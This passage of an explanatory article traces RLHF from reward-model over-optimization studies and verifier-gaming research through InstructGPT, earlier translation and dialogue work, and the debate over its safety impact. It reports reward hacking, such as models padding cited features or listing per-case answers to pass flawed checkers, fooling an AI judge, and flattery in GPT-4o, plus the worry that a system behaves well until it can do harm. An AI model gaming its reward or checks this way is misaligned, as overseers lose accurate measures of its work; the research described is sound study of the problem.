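For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height β*d*. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = exp(2) = 7.4, a KL of about 55 nats, and the gain is 1.48. The table shows both curves. The coefficients are illustrative, but they reproduce the paper's findings that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-*n* and peaks at a somewhat higher gold score.

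| KL in nats | *d* | Gain, best-of-*n* (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Gain, reinforcement learning (α = 0.6, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | – | 0.02 |

Best-of-*n* would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to reach 25 nats, so in practice it can't lose all of its gain. Reinforcement learning can go far enough to lose all of its gain because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

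### What moved the peak

**Size of the reward model.** With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Larger reward models therefore let the policy move further from its starting point and gain more. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the example above, cutting β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gain to 3.0 and moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400.

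Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, though the trend was less regular than the trend with reward model size. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons was no better than training for one, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

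Gao and colleagues tested policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model faster.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a KL penalty had slowed it down, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Lambert's textbook instead holds that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance. In these runs, the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. These results are compatible with the 2020 experiment,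 where a strong penalty could have worked by keeping the policy on the rising part of the curve.

### The gold model's own mistakes

A gold model makes the true reward easy to measure, but it removes one of the main sources of error in real RLHF, which is that human judgments can be wrong. If people prefer a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object, a perfect copy of their preferences will prefer it too. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. They add that the proxy and gold models may make correlated mistakes, which would make over-optimization look less severe than it is with real human preferences.

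One example shows that the gold model could be wrong too. The question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling found "A sponge," which the gold model scored 0.48. With 100 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge.

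### Tests on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. They wanted a rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. For a simplified model of the problem, they proved that the gain can't exceed

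σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and *p* is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy further helps only until *K* reaches the second term. After that, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and extra optimization risks chasing errors.

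The experiment measured the peak gain for proxies trained on *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. The square root of log *M* fitted the peaks very well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in *M*. Plain log *M* fitted almost as well (0.990), so the test firmly establishes only that returns diminish steeply. If the gain followed the square root exactly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by 41%. The pattern held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. The study used best-of-*n* and reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, and it didn't test human labels.

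*APLOT* (2025) ran a similar test with proxies built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a gold model of 27 billion parameters. The gold score for several standard reward models levelled off or fell beyond a KL of only 2 nats, but it kept improving with the paper's own method, which adapts the margin between preferred and rejected responses. The larger recent reward models have therefore not removed the problem.

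Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and related methods. In those tests, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one, according to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026). This is more consistent with Gao and colleagues' results than it appears, because under DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

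### Rewards that a program checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on answers checked by a program. The program isn't trained, so answers can't fall outside its training data, but it can accept wrong ones. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east." Models trained on verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often listed the answer for each train instead, and the checker accepted the list. Models without this training, such as GPT-4o, did not. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the training caused the behavior.

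In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A model explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that mattered. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several flawed checkers and also scored every answer with the exact program.

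| Checker used in training | Its own final score | True score at the end (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the true score | 0.871, the average of two runs |
| Accepts any set of features that is enough to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second checker can't detect padding, because citing every feature always determines the decision. The model learned to cite about eight features where three mattered. The third checker gave almost every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The harm from the second checker recurred in all ten replication runs and exceeded two standard errors in seven, but its size varied. The study covers one narrow task, though its curve has the same shape as the one from 2020.

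### Remedies with measured effects

Collecting fresh labels is among the remedies with the best evidence. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance into *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the gain. In the example above, going from one round to two adds 1.0, and going from three to four adds only 0.4. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Gains levelled off after three rounds in the simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, which roughly matches the formula. In the same simulation, training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest ones.

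Several reward models together can be harder to exploit than one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in Gao and colleagues' setup. The 2017 system averaged the scores of its three reward models, but using the lowest score is more cautious. If three models give one response 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0, and another 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the first response has the higher average but the second has the higher minimum. This helps only where the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues, as cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

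Changing how the policy trains can also reduce reward hacking. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits tend to be narrow spikes in the reward, where a small change to the model changes its score sharply. They penalized steep gradients to steer training away from these spikes. This worked better than a KL penalty with learned reward models, rule-based rewards and AI judges. In one run without the gradient penalty, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the judge on school mathematics, and its true accuracy collapsed. The method does not protect against reward errors that are consistent over a wide range of responses.

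Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that watching training more closely is not enough to tell whether the answers a verifier accepts are correct, because the record of prompts, responses and pass marks would look the same either way. Someone has to check some of those answers independently. In their language model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such checks reversed the decline.

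Developers also add a learned reward model or an AI judge to the checker to test whether a response does what the user meant. This helps protect the checker's reward from over-optimization, which learned reward models themselves needed protection from in 2020. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that adding a reward model or judge means running another model throughout training.

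## The assembled method: summarization in 2020 and InstructGPT in 2022

By 2020 OpenAI had all the main parts of the method. Stiennon and colleagues combined them for one task, summarizing Reddit posts. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues did the same for almost any request that OpenAI's customers sent.

### Summaries that beat the human-written ones

The main test in 2020 was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one the post's writer supplied. A score of 50% means the model does as well as the writer. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback scored 61%, while a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries scored 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model scored about 70%.

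Some of this came from length. The feedback models learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit, and labelers tend to prefer longer summaries because they cover more of the post. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which systems wrote the summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal length. The larger model's score fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The correction assumes that extra length helps every system equally, which may not be true, but the feedback model was also ahead of the supervised model when the two were compared separately at each length.

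Labelers also rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The larger feedback model received the top score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries and 20% for the supervised model. The biggest gain was in coverage. For example, in one post a nervous 20-year-old asks for advice about cycling to the beach with a girl he has just met. The supervised model's summary mentions the girl and the beach and asks what to bring. The feedback model's summary adds that this is his first date ever, that they are cycling there, and that he is nervous. The feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones, so a team that relied on ROUGE would have concluded that the training had made the summaries worse.

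### News articles without news training

The researchers also gave the models news articles to summarize, although the fine-tuning had used only Reddit posts. The table shows labelers' average ratings out of 7.

| System | Learned to summarize from | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised model | Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B pretrained model | Examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
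| 6.7B feedback model | Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B supervised model | News | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written summaries | – | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model from Google | News | 316 | 5.92 |

A model trained to imitate Reddit summaries scored lower on news articles than one that had only seen a few examples in its prompt. Training on comparisons helped, and the feedback model scored close to a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though the feedback model's summaries were little more than half as long. Its ratings rose with length, so it might have scored higher with longer summaries, but this extrapolates from the short ones it wrote. The human-written news summaries are also a fairly weak standard, because labelers rated the first three sentences of the article higher.

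### The missing comparison

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, in addition to the thousands of hours of labeling. An Atari run in 2017 had needed one GPU for about a day.

The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for free, while the feedback models also learned from 64,832 judgments by trained, paid labelers. The experiment therefore changed both the training method and the amount of careful human work. A fair test would have been to pay the same labelers to write good summaries for the same number of hours, then train a supervised model on those summaries. Stiennon and colleagues say this was too expensive. It is well established that comparisons improved a model trained to imitate ordinary web data, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of labelers' time than writing them.

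The researchers still expected comparisons to scale better to tasks that are hard to demonstrate. The method also needs no reference answers once the reward model exists, so the policy could train on 287,790 posts, of which only 123,169 had a human summary that passed the researchers' filters.

### From one task to whatever customers asked

In 2017 each game had its own agent and its own reward model, and in 2020 the whole system was for one kind of summary. InstructGPT used a single reward model for every kind of request. Labelers sorted the customers' prompts in the reward model's dataset as follows:

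| Kind of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Generating text, such as stories or advertisements | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Summarization was the entire task in 2020, but it made up only about one in 24 requests to InstructGPT. InstructGPT also had to work out a new goal from each prompt, which was a new feature of the method. An Atari agent could learn only the goal that its labelers had in mind.

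Other researchers were already training models to follow instructions, using academic datasets rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues tested two collections of these datasets, FLAN and T0, by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than a GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations for only about 13,000 prompts. The researchers attributed these results to the academic datasets' emphasis on tasks with answers that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

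### Three steps and their data

The recipe that became standard after InstructGPT has three steps:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model imitates demonstrations that labelers wrote for 12,725 prompts. Labelers wrote 11,295 of these prompts and customers the other 1,430. The number of separate instructions was smaller, because the researchers built several prompts from one instruction by varying the examples in it.
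2. **Training the reward model.** Labelers ranked responses to 33,207 prompts, of which 26,584 came from customers.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy practices on 31,144 prompts, all from customers, and the reward model scores its responses. This step needs no new human labels. The policy wrote 256,000 responses, or about eight per prompt.

The customer prompts came from a website where people could try earlier InstructGPT models, and OpenAI notified them there that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and removed personal information from the training set. They tested the models on prompts from customers who had no prompts in the training set.

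### Repairing lost skills with pretraining text

Reinforcement learning made GPT-3 better at customers' requests but worse at several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax," and they worried that it would give people a reason to use the more capable but less aligned model. Since a stronger KL penalty did not fix the problem, they added a second term to the training objective:

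average of [*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*))] + γ × average of [log π(*z*)]

The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty, averaged over the policy's responses *y* to customer prompts *x*. In the second part, *z* is a passage from GPT-3's training text, and log π(*z*) is higher when the policy predicts that passage well. This is the pretraining objective, so the model continues its original training while it learns the new task. The weight γ, which is unrelated to the discount factor of the same symbol, was 27.8. The policy also trained on eight pretraining passages for each response it wrote.

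The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO | After PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
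| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The added term recovered most of the loss. It helped less when the prompt had no worked examples, and the model then scored 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5 for plain GPT-3. The supervised model had already fallen to 15.8, so imitation caused part of the loss. Training the smallest model for twice as long also pushed its reading scores slightly below GPT-3's again.

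Training on pretraining text during PPO can restore unwanted behavior as well as useful abilities. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic scorer rated 52% of the smallest PPO model's answers both true and informative. With the pretraining term, the figure was 29%, not far above the 19% for GPT-3 of the same size. However, labelers' overall preferences hardly changed, and the name InstructGPT refers to the models trained with this term.

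### What InstructGPT did better

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The small model did worse than the large GPT-3 on some benchmarks. With worked examples, it scored 58 on SQuAD v2 against GPT-3's 70, and 56% on HellaSwag against 79%. People preferred its answers because it did what they asked, while GPT-3 often continued the prompt instead. For example, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story assignments. The large InstructGPT wrote the story, though very little of its training data was in French.

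The test prompts may have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

Results on other qualities were mixed:

- **Invented facts.** When a task called for using only the supplied text, as in summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.
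- **Truthfulness.** The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but its results section calls the improvement small, though significant. The acknowledgments thank two of the test's creators for noticing that automatic scoring overstated the gains from PPO. It is therefore clearer that truthfulness improved than by how much.
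- **Toxicity.** InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, and about as many as GPT-3 when it didn't. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic, with an average score of 0.40 against 0.29 for the largest models. This fits a model that has become better at following instructions of any kind.
- **Bias.** There was no improvement on two tests of social stereotypes. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT became more certain of its choices, which both tests count as greater bias.

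InstructGPT also made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. The researchers suspect this happened because too few training prompts contained false assumptions.

All this took little computation compared with pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and PPO with the pretraining term took 60, together less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining. These figures leave out experimental runs and the labelers' pay. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in this kind of training was a better use of money than training a larger model.

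### Demonstrations or reinforcement learning?

The first two steps each added human work, and the paper's results only partly separate their effects. The best single figure comes from a direct comparison at 175 billion parameters, in which labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore improved considerably on demonstrations alone, although the supervised model was already better than GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

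How much demonstrations and reinforcement learning each contributed depended on the measure. On TruthfulQA, with a standard question-and-answer prompt, the automatic scorer rated 25% of GPT-3's answers true and informative, compared with 27% of the supervised model's and 75% of the PPO model's. Even allowing for the scorer's bias, demonstrations seem to have contributed little here. Labelers rated the supervised model's outputs the least toxic but also liked them least, perhaps because they were very short or broken.

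The 73.4% does not measure the exact contribution of reinforcement learning. The supervised model in this comparison had trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the InstructGPT models started from versions that had trained for two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The InstructGPT models also benefited from rankings for 33,000 more prompts, so the comparison missing in 2020 is missing here too.

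Third, win rates can't simply be combined across comparisons. The FLAN model won 29.8% of its comparisons with the supervised model, and InstructGPT won 73.4%. From these figures, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts an 87% win rate for InstructGPT over the FLAN model, but the actual rate was 78%. Dividing the 85% win rate over GPT-3 into shares for demonstrations and reinforcement learning would have the same problem.

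### The recipe in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use all three steps, but few now use them in their 2022 form. Lambert traces the change through laboratories' published training reports. DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, was first trained on more than 100,000 examples of written reasoning, then went through a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its developers next fine-tuned it on about 800,000 filtered examples, mostly its own reasoning. Only the last stage used reward models trained on preferences. Reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, compared with less than 2% for InstructGPT.

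By 2026 several laboratories were training specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then training a final model to imitate them all. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 combined nine specialists, while DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each combined more than ten.

RLHF is still used, mainly where no program can check the answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight training stages that start with supervised fine-tuning, continue through reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools, and end with RLHF to improve open-ended answers. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work.

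Supervised fine-tuning has been harder to drop. *What Broke & Why* describes a model whose search queries were so malformed that every attempt failed the format check, so the reward never changed. A few hundred well-formed examples got learning started. The order of the steps is flexible. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models, three of which had supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, while two others had no reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, whereas InstructGPT's labelers wrote theirs by hand.

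These accounts come mostly from developers who release their models openly. Lambert notes that developers have not published full training details for the most complex models, so ChatGPT and Claude may have been trained differently.

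## Other sources of the method, and the dispute over its effect on safety

The Atari project gave language-model RLHF its central idea, a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Several other parts of the method appeared first in work on translation, summarization and chatbots. By 2018, one translation group had trained a model on a reward learned from human judgments.

### Rewards from word overlap

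During training, a language model learns to predict each word of a human-written text from the correct earlier words. When it writes, it predicts from its own earlier words instead, so one mistake can lead to others. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. To avoid it, they had the network write complete texts and trained it with REINFORCE, using each text's BLEU or ROUGE score as the reward.

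"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" (2015) started from a network already trained to predict the next word, because a random policy would make no progress. It first used reinforcement learning only for the last few words of each text, then gradually extended it toward the beginning. The resulting models did better than ordinarily trained ones on summarization, translation and image captioning.

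This work already used a pretrained policy and a single reward at the end of each text, but the reward still measured word overlap with a human-written reference.

### Chatbots and simulated raters

Dialogue researchers had used reinforcement learning since the 1990s, often with hand-built templates for one narrow purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) applied it to open conversation. When two copies of the starting model talked to each other, they tended to get stuck repeating "See you later." The researchers had two copies talk for up to five turns and used a formula to reward replies that added something new, fit the conversation, and didn't invite a dull answer such as "I have no idea." The new model kept conversations going longer, but the researchers had to decide in advance what made a good reply.

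Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, came closer to the later method. In their abstract, published a month after the Atari paper, they call translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback." They started from a trained translator, used A2C, the algorithm from the Atari experiments, and treated each translation as a bandit problem with one rating.

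The researchers simulated the human ratings, however, by distorting BLEU scores. They rounded the scores to a few levels, like star ratings, skewed them to imitate harsh or generous raters, and added random noise matched to real ratings of 7,200 sentences. The translator still improved, and realistic amounts of noise did little harm. This suggested that learning from real ratings was feasible, but random noise in individual ratings is easier to learn from than a bias that all raters share.

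### Learning from real people

Some dialogue projects did use real people. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), by Li, Ranzato and others, trained a question-answering system on feedback from paid online workers. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) has a section titled "Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback." Its users reported at the end of a conversation whether the system had completed their task, and the policy learned directly from those reports. Without a reward model, the policy could learn only from conversations that a person had held with the system.

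Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, added a reward model. Students fluent in German and English judged 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated each translation from 1 to 5, and another 14 compared the translations in pairs. The researchers fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss from the 2017 Atari paper for the comparisons. They then trained a translation model with each reward model.

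| Training | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Starting translator | 27.0 |
| Learning directly from the 800 rated translations | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 |

As on Atari, the reward model let the researchers get more training out of a small number of judgments. They also kept the sampling temperature low so that the translator wouldn't produce text that the reward model hadn't learned to score. One purpose of the KL penalty, which came from separate work on music and chatbots, is to prevent the same problem.

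The result for ratings fits poorly with the OpenAI researchers' finding that comparisons were more consistent. Here the students who gave ratings agreed with one another about as well as those who made comparisons, scoring 0.23 and 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adjusting for each student's habits, such as always rating generously, raised the ratings score to 0.28. But a gap of 0.3 BLEU from 800 translations is small, and these raters did not have to judge a policy whose output kept changing, which made ratings drift in OpenAI's early language experiments.

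An earlier project by some of the same researchers tried to learn from 148,000 star ratings that shoppers gave to translated product titles. It failed, and they blamed unreliable ratings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objected that nobody had evaluated how reliable comparisons were in the work on summaries and language models. This overstates the case, since Ziegler and colleagues had published their labelers' rather low agreement rates the year before.

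### Two summarization projects in September 2019

Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, trained a model on human judgments of chatbot replies. Workers answered four yes-or-no questions about replies in more than 15,000 conversations with Amazon's Alexa, such as whether a reply was on topic or interesting. The researchers used the model's predictions to help choose among 15 candidate replies and as an extra term in supervised training, but didn't use reinforcement learning.

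The closest parallel to the OpenAI work appeared in the same month. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. They found that more than half of the summaries that ROUGE rated as good were not good according to people. Their reward model, a small network on top of the pretrained language model BERT, agreed with people much better than ROUGE did and needed no reference summary. Turning the ratings into pairs and fitting them with the Bradley–Terry formula worked slightly better than predicting the ratings directly, the opposite of the translation result.

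They then trained one summarizer on the learned reward and an otherwise similar one on ROUGE. Three people rated both summarizers' output for 20 articles. The summarizer trained on the learned reward scored higher on 75% of the articles, and the other scored higher on 15%. The test was small, and reinforcement learning affected only the part of the system that selected sentences, while a separate network, trained by imitation, rewrote them.

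| Project | Where the reward came from | Reward model learned from people | Reinforcement learning on the text generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues, 2015 | BLEU or ROUGE | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | Hand-designed formulas | No | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | BLEU with simulated human errors | No | Yes |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | Ratings or comparisons | Yes | Yes |
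| Yi and colleagues, 2019 | Yes-or-no judgments | Yes | No |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Ratings | Yes | Only on sentence selection |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Choosing the best of four texts | Yes | Yes |

Ziegler and colleagues described the Böhm project as a more detailed study of one dataset, and their own as a broader study on a larger computational scale. Their main additions were the KL penalty and the use of a large, general language model as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. The 2018 translation system already had most of the other parts, so researchers working on text might well have reached RLHF for language models without the work on games, although that system borrowed its comparison loss from the Atari paper.

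### Why the Atari researchers moved to language

OpenAI's language work grew directly out of the Atari project. Paul Christiano, who had first written about the topic in 2015, describes the history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post on an online forum about AI alignment. For the 2017 project, he considered using only synthetic feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

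Christiano planned to have a language version ready by the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype on LSTMs, an older kind of language network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI around then, started a larger team in 2018, which finished the first language experiments in 2019. Christiano then led the summarization project. Some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led this work, which became InstructGPT.

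Ziegler and colleagues chose language for reasons of both capability and safety. On capability, they argued that supervised training doesn't correct the mistakes a model makes in its own writing, and that nobody can write a formula for a good conversation. Their safety reason was that people express complicated goals and values in words, so an AI system needs to handle language to learn them.

The researchers also wanted methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from AI assistants, and a new model learns from the answer. Both methods need models that can talk with people and use human judgments for training, so RLHF was a first step toward them.

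### The case that it helped safety

Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They argued that alignment research had mostly consisted of theory and small experiments, while their work tested a technique in a product that customers used. The technique cost little compared with pretraining, so companies had less reason to skip it. They also wrote that their models were not fully aligned or fully safe.

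Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by their expected consequences, then train it to take actions that people judge well. He expected two difficulties with this approach. The consequences of an action can be hard to judge, and a capable system might behave well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in these difficulties. He hoped that making the basic method work would get people working on its deeper problems.

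### Did it speed up AI?

The most common objection is that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, which brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, since imitation worked nearly as well, and that someone would have developed it anyway once it became valuable. He added that holding it back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer, followed by a more sudden catch-up. He compared deliberately making AI less helpful to opposing improvements to the tax system so that people will resent taxes more. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

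Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the replies. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and he saw RLHF as almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found this figure unreasonable, but the two meant different things by AI investment. Habryka was counting a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. Christiano then accepted the estimate as plausible.

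They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of advanced AI, and neither based his estimate on a measurement. Christiano guessed that without the release, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected much of the new investment to go directly into building more general AI and worried about more companies joining the race.

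Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more weight to the free and simple chat interface, and to the public not knowing how good language models had become. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect. Habryka thought good examples would have been much harder to produce, especially ones that stop a model from making offensive remarks.

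In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that sometimes insulted and threatened users. Habryka treated it as a test case because it seemed to have had no RLHF. But he was guessing about its training, and others in the discussion suspected that Microsoft had trained it badly. The chatbot repeated itself a lot, which better models without RLHF did not do.

The InstructGPT results offer some support for Habryka, because labelers preferred the final model to the supervised one 73% of the time. But that figure measures single answers, and a product's popularity also depends on how easy it is to use. Both estimates may also leave out a later effect. RLHF gave companies experience in applying reinforcement learning to language models, and by 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning at much larger scale to train reasoning models on checkable answers. If that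 experience helped, RLHF sped up AI more than the 2023 discussion suggests, though the earlier work on translation and summaries shows that RLHF was not the only way to gain it.

### Does it hide problems?

Another objection is that RLHF trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad to people, which is different from avoiding behavior that is bad. The remaining problems would then be harder to see, and companies might overestimate how safe their models are.

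Christiano agreed that some bad behavior looks fine, but thought that RLHF made such problems easier to study. Researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a weak judge and check the results with a stronger one. He also doubted that visible problems would force companies to find deeper solutions, because companies could hide most of the problems with cruder fixes.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 supports both sides to some extent. The company's tests missed the problem, but it became obvious within days. Research on flattery and on models that mislead their evaluators has also grown, partly because RLHF produces real examples. Bad behavior that nobody notices after release is a harder problem, and this incident can't show how common it is.

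### Would safety researchers have done better to work on something else?

Some critics accept that RLHF is useful but think safety researchers should have left it to companies, which needed it for their products. Christiano considers a version of this the best argument against the impact of his work. Most of the more ambitious methods built on RLHF did not work well with models the size of GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop the basic method. He had expected debate and similar techniques to start producing interesting results with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need.

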